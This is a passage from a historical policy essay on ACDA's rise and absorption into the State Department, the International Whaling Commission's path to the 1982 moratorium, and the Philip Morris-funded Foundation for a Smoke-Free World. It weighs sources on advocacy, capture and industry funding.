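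Nixon's next director was Fred Iklé, a defense intellectual with doubts about arms control. Graham says Iklé effectively restored the agency in the mid-1970s. Krepon instead stresses that the change brought in new analysts who opposed agreements with the Soviets, and that the staff began to split into two camps. Both may be right, since Iklé could have rebuilt the agency's standing while changing what it argued for.

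### Arms control impact statements

Congress was also unhappy with the agency. In 1974 a House subcommittee reported complaints that ACDA was "too timid in contesting Government policy." The following year Congress tried to strengthen the agency by requiring the executive branch, whenever it requested money for certain weapons, to send Congress a statement of how they would affect arms control.

The requirement covered all nuclear weapons programs and any other military program that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. The National Security Council could add others on ACDA's advice. The law also entitled the agency's director to "full and timely access to detailed information" about these programs.

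The first statements reached Congress in August 1976. In *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that they had done little of what Congress intended (Staats, 1977). An ACDA official told GAO staff that about 70 defense programs might legally have needed a statement, but only 16 had one. Most statements were one paragraph long and dwelt on the weapon's advantages. They also arrived after Congress had authorized the year's defense budget, and just before the final vote on military spending.

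Defense officials feared that critics would use the statements to attack their programs, so they disclosed as little as they could. One told GAO, "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot." Some of their colleagues thought it unfair to ask a program's supporters to write the case against it. Tirole expected advocates to hold back damaging evidence in this way.

The law may even have made it harder for ACDA to get information. According to one of its officials, the Defense Department used to answer questions by telephone and supply copies of documents. After the law passed, the department wanted meetings to discuss exactly what the agency needed and why, and sometimes let ACDA's analysts read a document only if they took no notes. ACDA could appeal a refusal but was reluctant to, because it needed the department's help with international negotiations. Its staff spent 6,400 hours on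 the second year's statements, much of it arguing with other agencies about what the law required.

There is little sign that the statements changed any weapons program. State Department officials told Staats's staff that the process had raised no arms control issues beyond those the government had already addressed. A National Security Council staff member saw more value in it, as a last chance to raise issues that other meetings had missed. Coverage did improve, and GAO's 1978 review, *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements*, found that the latest statements covered about half of the 300 budget items that met the criteria. But the law barred courts from enforcing the requirement, and Congress repealed it in April 1994, according to notes in *22 U.S.C. · Chapter 35*.

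### Warnke and the Reagan years

In 1977 President Carter chose Paul Warnke, a strong supporter of arms control, to run the agency and lead the next round of SALT talks. Opponents of a new treaty fought the nomination. The Senate confirmed Warnke as director by 70 votes to 29, but as negotiator by only 58 to 40. The second vote fell short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty, a sign that Carter might not be able to get one through the Senate. Warnke resigned in late 1978 to avoid distracting from the debate over the treaty. Two more directors followed before Carter left office in January 1981.

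TIME's *Uproar over Arms Control* reported that President Reagan fired his first ACDA director, Eugene Rostow, in January 1983, while his administration was divided over how to answer Soviet proposals on missiles in Europe. In Reagan's early years, Krepon writes, the agency usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to make them. In the 1960s, ACDA had pushed for a treaty while much of the State Department resisted.

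Goodby and Koplow say that appointees hostile to arms control "captured" the agency's senior ranks. Elected presidents had appointed people who agreed with them, so this was not capture in the strict sense that Carpenter and Moss defend, in which an industry bends an agency away from the public interest. But an outsider could no longer tell from the agency's mandate what it would recommend, and a president who appointed a skeptic lost the adviser Congress had meant to provide.

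The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, thought in 1989 that the agency was too weak. Lind (1989), in *The State Department and Arms Control*, described it as "outgunned" by State Department bureaus with equal or greater expertise. Lind wrote that most of its directors had survived by allying themselves with the secretary of state or the national security adviser. He wanted to transfer some of the State Department's arms control work to the agency because he thought the department's diplomats were too ready to make concessions to Moscow.

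### The test moratorium and the case for abolition

By the end of the Cold War, the agency was losing senior staff, and most arms control ambassadors now worked for the State Department. The Stimson Center concluded in December 1992 that arms control expertise had spread through the government, leaving ACDA ahead in only a few areas. But it doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention, a global ban, would have come about without ACDA's technical knowledge and prodding. Krepon, who wrote the assessment with two colleagues, recalls that they preferred to rebuild the agency around stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

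The new Clinton administration was slow to appoint a director, partly out of deference to the State Department, which wanted to absorb the agency. Graham ran it in the meantime. In 1993 the Pentagon and other national security agencies wanted to conduct new underground nuclear tests, and Graham argued that testing would undermine efforts to dissuade other countries from acquiring the bomb. In July Clinton extended the American moratorium on testing. Graham later wrote that for a long time ACDA had been alone in supporting the extension.

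This is better evidence for the value of a separate advocate than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is, because the agency opposed most of the national security establishment and the president took its side. Taylor's *Battling The Bomb* quotes Graham's prediction that the decision probably meant the end of all nuclear testing everywhere, but China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since.

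The agency also survived the State Department's attempt to absorb it in 1993. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Energy supported its independence, while the White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs' office were neutral, leaving only the State Department opposed. Several of the departments that ACDA was supposed to restrain were therefore more comfortable with its independence than the State Department was.

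Heritage changed its recommendation after Republicans won Congress in 1994. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, John Tierney (1995) argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out and left too little to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, also objected to its mandate. He thought arms control was one of several ways to protect the country, and that it was wrong to direct an agency to promote it as the preferred one. He credited Reagan's military buildup with bringing the Soviets back to negotiations.

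Tierney's first argument soon looked weak, because within two years countries had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and had completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. ACDA had worked on both. His objection to advocacy is more serious, since an agency with a mission may recommend an agreement that a neutral adviser would reject. Critics had long accused ACDA of pursuing "arms control for the sake of arms control" and neglecting the detection of violations.

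Holum answers that clashing views produce better policy, which is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's case for opposed advocates. The Pentagon could always argue the other side. Tierney himself saw some value in independence. He opposed keeping a separate agency to argue for agreements, but he proposed two new commissions of separate experts to check them. One would cover treaty compliance and the other nonproliferation, and both would be free of the biases and pressures within the executive branch.

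### The deal over the Chemical Weapons Convention

Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics." He wanted the State Department to take over ACDA and two other agencies, which handled development aid and public information abroad. Holum, ACDA's director since late 1993, held off the merger in 1995 with help from Clinton and Vice President Gore.

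The Chemical Weapons Convention then gave Helms leverage, because the treaty had to pass through his committee and he could hold it up there. Clinton needed the Senate to approve it by early 1997 so that the United States could join as an original member and influence the inspection rules.

In December 1996 the White House told Holum that the agency's independence had to end. He asked his closest advisers whether to "negotiate or fight," and all of them favored negotiating. The agency had little support left in Congress or the White House. All four of its assistant directors had left by early 1997, and Holum expected Helms to block their replacements. He kept open the option of asking Clinton to preserve the agency if the State Department offered bad terms.

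The negotiations over the merger ended on April 18, 1997, and six days later the Senate approved the convention, which the agency had done much to negotiate. Officially, the merger was part of a program to make government more efficient. But in an oral history published by ADST (2016), a diplomat called it "part of the price" for Helms's cooperation and added that few people would admit this. Krepon and Graham also link the merger to the treaty, as does the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, which adds that the State Department had wanted to eliminate the agency since the start of the administration.

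### The safeguards and how they lapsed

Holum's team tried to preserve an independent adviser inside the State Department. The head of arms control would become an under secretary of state who was also a senior adviser to the president. Holum recalls that State Department negotiators found it "shocking, if not laughable," that a subordinate who disagreed with the secretary might take the disagreement to the president. He settled the matter with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright as they drove to and from a White House meeting. They took opposite sides at the meeting, and on the way back Albright said this had worked well and agreed to the plan.

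The agency pressed for a formal presidential order, hoping the arrangement would outlast Clinton. After a long debate, the White House issued Presidential Decision Directive 65 (PDD/NSC-65) on June 23, 1998. It provided that the under secretary "shall be invited to attend all National Security Council meetings" on arms control, and applied the same rule to the council's committees. The State Department would chair the interagency policy group on nonproliferation and could require the group on arms control to meet.

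Under the wider agreement, the under secretary could send the president a memorandum through the secretary of state, who could add comments but had to forward it. The under secretary could also disagree with the secretary in the council, and that alone would send an issue to the president. Some of the agency's other powers were harder to save. Its general counsel became an associate legal adviser in the State Department, although the under secretary could still use that lawyer's opinion when the department's chief lawyer disagreed. ACDA secured only an office for its verification staff, but Congress later made that office a full bureau.

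The merger took effect on April 1, 1999, and the new arrangement had less than two years to become routine before George W. Bush took office. His under secretary, John Bolton, openly disliked formal arms control agreements. Holum writes that Bolton relied on staff who shared his views and let other offices languish. In the following years the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, opposed a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and announced that it would not seek to ratify the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

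A separate agency would probably not have prevented these decisions, because Bush could have appointed a director who agreed with him, as Reagan had done. Graham argues more narrowly that when a president sidelined ACDA, its laws, staff and offices remained, so a later director could revive it. Once the State Department had absorbed those offices, it could reorganize them until little of the agency was left. This argument fits the earlier history better, since Iklé had revived ACDA after it was sidelined.

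In 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, over a written protest from Albright and Holum. The department's inspector general had found unclear lines of authority, uneven workloads and unproductive competition among the bureaus. Holum thinks the smaller verification bureau probably survived because conservatives in Congress liked it. Graham says that by then the administration did not care whether the under secretary had an independent place in the council's meetings or could reach the president directly. Clinton's directive had relied on later presidents wanting to hear an independent opinion.

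### Lost access and expertise

In *Organizing for Arms Control*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ratz (2013) used case studies and interviews to examine the merger's effects. He concluded that it had weakened the government's ability to analyze arms control problems and make decisions about them. In passages that Holum quotes, Ratz found it "virtually impossible" for the top arms control official to give the president a view that contradicted the secretary of state's. He also described the "crowding out" of technical experts. There were fewer senior posts, and more of them went to career diplomats, who usually move to another subject after about three years. Diplomats who stayed long enough to master arms control often saw their careers stall.

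Ratz recommended a new independent agency. His interviews are good evidence that officials had lost access and colleagues, but they cannot show how often this changed policy. Holum gives the example of the civilian nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States negotiated with India from 2005 to 2007. Experts in the State Department argued that helping a nuclear-armed country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would make the treaty harder to enforce elsewhere. The department wanted closer ties with India and did not take their argument further. This was the kind of conflict that McCloy and Rusk had described in 1961. Holum concedes that the deal would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, perhaps with better conditions.

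Some arms control also succeeded without the agency. President Obama's administration negotiated the New START treaty with Russia, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. But in 2010 the administration moved several arms control offices into the verification bureau. Senator Richard Lugar, a senior Republican on foreign policy, opposed combining arms control with verification. Holum shares the concern, because an official who wants to complete an agreement may too readily accept that the other side's compliance can be checked.

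In 2021 Goodby and Koplow urged President Biden to create a new agency that would also cover cyberweapons and artificial intelligence, but he did not. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would again merge the two bureaus that handled arms control and nonproliferation. The older arms control bureau closed that July. Kimball (2025) reports in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that current and former officials expected the change to reduce the government's capacity. One assistant secretary would do the work of two, and the under secretary would also take on counterterrorism and drug enforcement.

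Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, defend the merger, although both had worked on nonproliferation at the State Department. They agree that the department's regional bureaus had consistently sidelined the under secretary, who in 2024 had the smallest staff of any policy under secretary. The next smallest was almost 50% larger. They think that control over more programs would give the under secretary more influence. For example, the under secretary could make a country's security aid depend on its cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. That influence will help arms control only if the under secretary is willing to withhold the aid, even when doing so would strain relations with the country.

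## The whaling nations that voted to stop whaling

Unlike ACDA, which could argue for limits but not impose them, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) can set limits on whaling by a vote of its member governments. According to Mongabay's *global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), the IWC started as a "whaler's club" of the 14 biggest whaling nations. In 1982 it voted to set every commercial limit to zero.

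The commission's mandate comes from a convention that governments signed in Washington in December 1946. The preamble, printed in US Statutes at Large (1946), gives two aims: to conserve whale stocks and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry." The drafters expected these aims to be compatible, because larger stocks would eventually allow larger catches.

Members could change the whaling rules with three-quarters of the votes cast, but any government that objected within about 90 days was exempt. A government could also issue its own permits to kill whales for science, or leave the convention with six months' notice. Gambell, who was the commission's secretary for many years, doubts that governments would have approved the convention without the right to object (*International Management of Whales and Whaling*, 1993).

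### The blue whale unit

The commission took its main tool, the *blue whale unit*, from the whaling companies. In the 1930–31 season, Antarctic whalers killed more than 40,000 whales and produced more oil than they could sell. Sidney Holt, a British fisheries scientist who later advised the commission, writes in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that British and Norwegian companies then agreed to limit their catches, mainly to keep up the price of oil. To compare catches, the companies counted whales by the oil they yielded. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

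The commission kept the unit and limited factory ships in the Antarctic to 16,000 units a season, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war. Scientists from Britain, Norway and the United States had proposed that limit in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were. The Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past."

All the fleets shared this limit because the convention barred the commission from dividing it among countries or ships. The season closed for everyone when the total catch approached 16,000 units, so if one fleet spared a whale, another was likely to catch it. Companies responded by adding boats, in a race that became known as the "Whaling Olympics." The number of catcher boats in the Antarctic rose from 216 in 1949–50 to 270 two seasons later.

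The unit also rewarded killing the largest species first. A boat that killed one whale a day for 60 days would earn 60 units from blue whales, 30 from fin whales, 24 from humpbacks or 10 from sei whales. Blue whales remained the better target until finding one took twice as long as finding a fin whale. Even then, a boat hunting fin whales would take any blue whale it met, because one kill brought in twice the oil. Fin whales paid for the voyage, so whalers could keep killing blue whales long after there were too few to support a separate hunt.

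Blue whales made up 80–90% of the units caught in the Antarctic in the early 1930s, about half by the end of that decade, and only 8–11% between 1955 and 1963. The whalers turned to fin whales, then sei whales, then minke whales, which were so small that the unit did not include them. Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. The commission called this impractical and kept the unit until 1972.

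### Quotas and scientific advice

The commission's early scientific advisers came from the national delegations, and they adjusted their advice to what the commission might accept. In 1954 they thought a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they recommended 14,500 as a first step. The commission chose 15,000. The advisers also asked for the catch records of each factory ship, but the commission's statistics bureau withheld them because they were commercially sensitive.

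Norway and the Netherlands left the commission in 1959 in a dispute over how to share the catch. They later returned, and in 1962 the five nations with Antarctic fleets made an agreement outside the convention on national shares. In 1960, the commission had decided to appoint three independent experts on animal populations, including Holt. It promised to bring the catch limit into line with their findings by July 1964.

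The experts reported in 1963 that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 blue whale units. If whalers kept taking more, the fin whale would be nearly extinct within 10 to 20 years. The experts could not give a figure for sei whales.

The commission banned humpback hunting in the southern hemisphere and most blue whale hunting in the Antarctic, but it set the overall limit at 10,000 units. Holt recalls that many delegates who wanted 4,000 voted for 10,000. They expected at least three whaling countries to object to anything lower, which would have restored the old limit of 15,000, so the right to object weakened the rules even when nobody used it.

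Holt's figures show how far the limits were from the advice. All of them are in blue whale units.

| Antarctic season | Scientists' view of a safe catch | Limit | Reported catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 11,000–12,000 | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1963–64 | 2,500 from fin whales, none from blue or humpback | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1965–66 | About 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966–67 | Below 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,511 |

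When the 1964 deadline came, the United States and Australia proposed a limit of 4,000 units, falling to 2,000 within two years. The four nations that still had Antarctic fleets voted against it. No other proposal won three-quarters of the votes, so the next season had no official limit, and the whaling nations agreed to a voluntary limit of 8,000. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warned that it would not supply research if the commission used it for "the more efficient destruction of the resource." In 1965 Johan Ruud, the Norwegian who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned because the commission kept ignoring the committee's advice.

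The commission finally cut the limit sharply that year, to 4,500 units, and promised to bring it below the sustainable catch by 1967–68. By then the fleets could no longer find enough whales to fill the old limits. In 1962–63 they had caught only 11,306 of the 15,000 units allowed.

Russian scientists revealed in 1993 that the Soviet fleets had falsified their catch figures for decades. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union reported about 20% of the Antarctic catch but took about 30%, and its ships killed nearly 3,000 right whales, a species that whalers were forbidden to hunt. Norway had proposed putting international observers on factory ships in 1955, but the scheme did not begin until 1972.

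The mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s that when animals reproduce slowly, an industry can make the most money by wiping them out. Suppose a whale stock is worth $100 million and grows by 4% a year, while other investments return 8%. Whalers who take only the growth earn $4 million a year. If they kill all the whales and invest the proceeds, they earn $8 million a year. In practice, they would spread the killing over some years to avoid buying too many ships. Holt concludes that the quota talks were really about winding the industry down in an orderly way. If so, better information alone would not have saved the whales, because companies that knew exactly how many were left could still have profited by killing them.

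### How the majority changed

As catches fell, the companies left. Britain sold its last Antarctic expedition to Japan in 1963, and the Netherlands sold its only one the next year. Salvesen, the largest British whaling company, moved its profits into trucking. Norway sent its last full expedition in 1967–68, leaving Japan and the Soviet Union as the only countries with factory fleets in the Antarctic. The countries that had left could still vote in the commission, but they had less industry to protect, or none.

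In 1972 a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year *moratorium* on commercial whaling, meaning an agreed stop for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The commission, which had 14 member governments (Gambell, 1992, *Whither Whaling?*), declined. Its Scientific Committee also opposed the moratorium, arguing that a blanket ban repeated the mistake of the blue whale unit by treating many different stocks as one, and that scientists needed data from the hunt.

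Instead, the commission set limits by species and in 1975 adopted a formula for each stock. A whale population produces its largest surplus of young at an intermediate size, which scientists then put at roughly half its original size. The formula banned hunting of any stock more than 10% below that level. But the scientists could not estimate the numbers reliably, and small revisions caused large changes in the limits. By the early 1980s they could hardly agree on advice for any stock still open to hunting. Gambell considers this deadlock an important cause of the 1982 decision.

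The commission's membership was also changing. According to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*, many countries that had never hunted whales began joining in 1979. Not every newcomer opposed whaling. *Thirty-First Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 1979* (Brown, 1980) lists five countries that had joined in the previous year. Four of them, Chile, Peru, South Korea and Spain, had whaling industries, and the fifth, Seychelles, did not.

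Campaigners also put pressure on the commission. Hundreds of protesters marched when it met in Brighton, England, in July 1981, Reuters reported. Britain and the United States led the countries proposing a ban. Japan replied that there was no scientific evidence that whales were near extinction. The ban failed that year. However, the commission had already stopped factory ships from hunting any whales except minkes, and at this meeting it set the catch limits for sperm whales to zero.

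### The 1982 vote

The commission adopted the moratorium in Brighton on July 23, 1982, by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. The eight nations that still had whaling industries strongly objected, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Most of the governments that voted to stop whaling therefore had no whalers, although several had been whaling powers a generation earlier.

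The zero limits applied from the 1985–86 season for factory ships and from 1986 for coastal whaling. Some countries had asked for the delay because their companies had already contracted to deliver meat and oil. The decision required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting new limits, so it was not officially permanent.

The vote also changed the effect of a deadlock. Before 1982, a deadlock usually left a high limit in place, and in 1964 it left no limit. Since the moratorium, it has left the limit at zero. The three-quarters rule, which had helped whaling nations block strict quotas, now makes it hard for them to lift the ban. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary," according to *another close call whaling moratorium*, far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

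### Whaling since the moratorium

Under the 1946 convention, countries that wanted to continue whaling could exempt themselves from the moratorium by objecting to it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did so. Brazil accepted the moratorium and stopped hunting minke whales. The commission had no means of enforcing the ban, but Japan later withdrew its objection after the United States threatened Japanese fishing rights in American waters. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped whaling by the end of the decade.

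Japan then turned to scientific permits. The convention puts no limit on how many whales a government may allow its scientists to kill, and it requires them to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat could be sold. Australia challenged Japan's use of the permits at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits for Japan's Antarctic program were not for the purposes of scientific research, partly because Japan could not justify the number of whales it planned to kill. The court did not forbid all research whaling, and Japan began a new, smaller Antarctic program in late 2015.

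Japan left the commission in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunts, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway has hunted commercially under its objection to the moratorium since 1993 and kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to EIA, a campaign group. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

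Iceland may be the next to stop. In December 2024 an interim government issued whaling licenses for 2025 to 2029, but the current government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*). By September 2026, Icelandic whalers had killed 80 of the 150 fin whales allowed under that season's quota.

The moratorium also survived the 89-member commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that supporters dropped it on the last day.

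Whaling has therefore shrunk but not ended. *Another close call whaling moratorium* puts the number of whales killed between 1985 and 2006 at more than 24,000, or somewhat over 1,000 a year. In 1984–85, just before the ban, Japan and the Soviet Union took about 5,000 minke whales in the Antarctic. Antarctic whalers had killed 46,000 whales in the 1937–38 season, but most of the decline since then came before the ban.

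### Self-restraint or takeover?

Some evidence suggests that whaling nations restrained themselves. They voted to appoint independent scientists, accepted the 1965 cut, agreed to protect blue whales and eventually abandoned the blue whale unit. But they mostly gave up whales they could no longer catch. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Holt quotes, observed that the commission lowered the Antarctic limit only after the fleets had proved unable to fill it.

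The arrival of outsiders explains the 1982 vote better. In a commission of 14 members, four votes were enough to block a ban, and the countries still whaling could have supplied them. But the new members also had support from old whaling powers that no longer had a financial interest in the hunt. Britain, a member from the beginning, had argued in the 1940s for a higher Antarctic limit than the one the commission inherited, but its policy could change more easily once its companies had sold their ships. The moratorium probably needed both groups, so it is weak evidence that an industry will stop itself while it is still profitable.

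The remaining whaling nations complain that the commission abandoned its founding purpose, in effect accusing conservationists of capturing it. The Japan Whaling Association's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* stresses that the convention's preamble aims at both conservation and an orderly whaling industry. The convention also requires rules to rest on scientific findings and take the industry's interests into account. When Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, its government said that some members cared only about protecting whales and ignored the aim of an orderly industry.

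The complaint is weaker against the 1982 vote than against what followed. At the time, the scientists could not agree on safe catches, and the whaling nations had spent decades overriding scientific advice when it suited them. Pausing whaling to study the stocks was a reasonable way to conserve them.

By 1991, however, the Scientific Committee had recommended a new, much more cautious method of setting limits. It allowed no catch from a stock below half its original size, a threshold the commission raised to 54%. The commission accepted the method but never used it to reopen commercial whaling. In 1993 the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest at how the commission had treated the committee's advice, as Ruud had done when whaling nations were in control.

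Members who oppose any return to whaling have reasons that the 1946 convention does not mention, such as the cruelty of the hunt. They also doubt that anyone could police whaling, and the whaling nations' record supports that doubt. Even a cautious formula depends on honest catch reports, and the Soviet fleets had filed false ones for decades. Researchers have since documented similar falsification in Japan's coastal whaling, some of it while international observers were assigned to watch.

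## Anti-smoking and gambling charities paid for by the industry

Governments paid for the scientists who advised on the hydrogen bomb, for ACDA and for the whaling commission. Tobacco and gambling companies have themselves paid for organizations that try to reduce the harm from tobacco and gambling. Some companies gave the money by choice and could stop, while others paid because a legal settlement or a law required it.

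Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, chose to fund the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. A settlement with US states forced the big American cigarette makers to fund the American Legacy Foundation. In Britain, the charity GambleAware relied on donations from gambling companies until a compulsory levy replaced the donations.

### Philip Morris's pledge

In September 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years, a total of $960 million, to a new nonprofit whose stated aim was to end smoking. The company was the only contributor at the time, as Meyer (2017) noted in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*. The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had earlier worked on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO).

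According to Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017), the grant terms and bylaws of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World kept tobacco companies out of its governance. The foundation also said it expected money from other donors. A filmmaker who worked on the launch named the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg's charities as likely donors, and both quickly denied it. By June 2020 the foundation said only that it "may seek" other funding, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a profile by critics of the industry at the University of Bath.

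In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) found that the foundation's original agreement made its funding conditional on research into *tobacco harm reduction*. This means moving smokers to less dangerous sources of nicotine, such as e-cigarettes or devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris, the foundation's funder, was bringing out such products, so the foundation had to concentrate on a remedy that the company sold.

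In 2020 the company and the foundation changed the agreement's description of the foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence." They also added that nothing in the agreement stopped the foundation from exchanging information with the company. Legg and colleagues take the changes as a sign that Philip Morris was exerting influence and reserved the right to do so. The new wording alone doesn't show that anyone interfered with a particular study, but by accepting it the foundation gave up a protection that Yach had cited as proof of independence.

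The board was not much of a check either. Yach had appointed its members, and each received $50,000 a year, far more than such organizations usually pay, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage of the foundation.

The 12-year pledge also failed to protect the foundation's budget. Instead of the $80 million a year it had originally pledged, Philip Morris paid $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022. Even $80 million was only about 1% of the company's annual profits, and roughly half of its estimated annual spending on sponsoring Ferrari's Formula One team. A company that planned to keep selling cigarettes for decades could easily have afforded it, so the pledge was weak evidence that Philip Morris meant to stop.

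### Grants and research

In 2018 the foundation spent $7.6 million on communications, according to its tax return. Its contract with the public relations firm Ogilvy, at first worth about $540,000, grew to more than $5 million that year.

The foundation said it concentrated on low- and middle-income countries, but between 2020 and 2022 organizations in those countries received an average of 8% of its available funding each year, while organizations in the United States, Britain and the European Union received 85%. Only about one in six of the grantees on the 2019 return appeared to be based at academic institutions. Tobacco Tactics opposes the foundation, but it took these figures from the foundation's filings. The funding percentages are based on where recipients were located, so a London group's project in Malawi would count toward the 85%.

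Legg and colleagues studied the research itself, gathering more than 700 items from September 2017 to September 2021, including contracts, annual reports, articles and conference slides. They compared these with a list of methods that tobacco, drug, fossil fuel and other companies had used to shape science in their favor. The list has four broad groups of methods, and they found examples of all four.

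On one publishing platform where authors suggest their own peer reviewers, the foundation suggested one of its grantees, who wrote an entirely favorable review and declared no conflict of interest. The other reviewer asked for several changes. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the WHO's tobacco control treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The journal's chief editor and the guest editor both had financial ties to the foundation. The publisher later attached a notice to all nine papers about "credible concerns" over how the journal had handled them.

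Other examples involve undeclared funding. In an article on smoking in England during the Covid pandemic, a doctor said that neither he nor the research center he directed had received money from the tobacco industry. The journal's *Correction* (2021) added that the center had received grants from the foundation, and that Philip Morris funded the foundation. Many journals refuse research paid for by tobacco companies or require authors to declare it. These rules are hard to enforce when the money passes through a foundation and then its grantees.

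The comparison has weaknesses. Two of the three researchers devised the list of industry methods themselves, and the team looked for matches in one organization without checking how many they would find in a health charity with no industry money. For example, one type of industry-friendly research on the list covers work on phone apps that help people stop smoking, which such a charity might also fund. The researchers also relied mostly on public documents, and they don't claim that the foundation's researchers meant to help the industry. The undeclared grants and friendly reviews are stronger evidence than the number of matches, because they broke ordinary scientific rules regardless of intent.

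### The case for harm reduction

When an interviewer asked Yach whether the funding was a conflict of interest, he said he saw it "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest." The company wanted to sell smokers something other than cigarettes, and the foundation wanted smokers to stop burning tobacco, so he thought both could succeed. He thought it wrong to turn away money and expertise when the world had more than a billion smokers and smoking killed someone every six seconds. He also argued that people should judge research by its quality and not reject it because of who paid for it.

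Foundation-funded researchers and writers also argued that bans on safer products create black markets, as they said had happened with nicotine e-cigarettes in Australia, and that very high tobacco prices hurt the poor, who are more likely to smoke.

The day after the foundation's launch, 123 health groups asked Philip Morris to stop making and selling cigarettes immediately if it was serious. The company replied that its customers would switch to competitors' brands. This is plausible. Whaling crews had faced the same problem, because another fleet was likely to take any whale they spared. But this problem is a reason for companies to support limits that apply to all of them. In July 2017, two months before the launch, Reuters published internal documents showing that Philip Morris was working to weaken the WHO's tobacco treaty, which promotes such limits.

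The foundation's interests and the company's overlapped on e-cigarettes. They should have differed on measures that cut smoking without selling anything, such as cigarette taxes. Yet the head of a New Zealand research center that the foundation funded said higher tobacco taxes would punish Māori smokers, and called for easier access to vaping and heated tobacco instead. Philip Morris's New Zealand business then offered Māori customers discounted e-cigarettes. In Hong Kong, Philip Morris and one of the foundation's grantees both submitted evidence against a ban on the newer products. People can hold these views sincerely without being paid, and Legg and colleagues do not dispute that some newer products may reduce harm, but they object to cigarette makers having a part in the science and the policy.

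### The World Health Organization's refusal

The WHO announced in 2017 that it would not work with the foundation, and it advised governments not to either. In January 2019 Yach wrote to the WHO's executive board to propose cooperation, and 120 organizations and 182 individuals signed a response urging the board to reject it. *Public health round-up*, published in the WHO's journal, reported that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the board that the WHO would still not work with the foundation.

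In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada had already said they would not work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco industry money, according to *Heated tobacco products*. BRAC, a large development charity in Bangladesh, had returned a grant, and the University of Cape Town had said it would accept no more.

*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes these refusals entirely to the foundation's funding and its role as a proxy for the industry, not to any judgment of its specific arguments. The WHO lost little information by refusing, though the refusals can look unfair because research paid for by a company can turn out to be right. As with any adviser whose bias is known, the foundation could have told the WHO much only by reporting a finding that went against its funder,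 such as that e-cigarettes were dangerous. Whatever the research found, the WHO also had reason to refuse because a partnership would have helped a cigarette company present itself as an ally of public health.

Yach left in October 2021. Two years later the foundation and Philip Morris ended the pledge, and the company made a final payment of $122.5 million, equal to $17.5 million a year until 2030. If the company paid the full $80 million in each of the first two years, its contributions totaled about $400 million, or 42% of the original promise. The foundation's new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, had been a vice president for tobacco control at the American Cancer Society. In May 2024 the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

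Because of the lump sum, Philip Morris can no longer put pressure on the organization by reducing next year's payment. The change may not make the organization believable, though, since all its money up to then had come from a cigarette company. To continue after 2030, it will need donors who have not given so far.

### Money from the 1998 tobacco settlement

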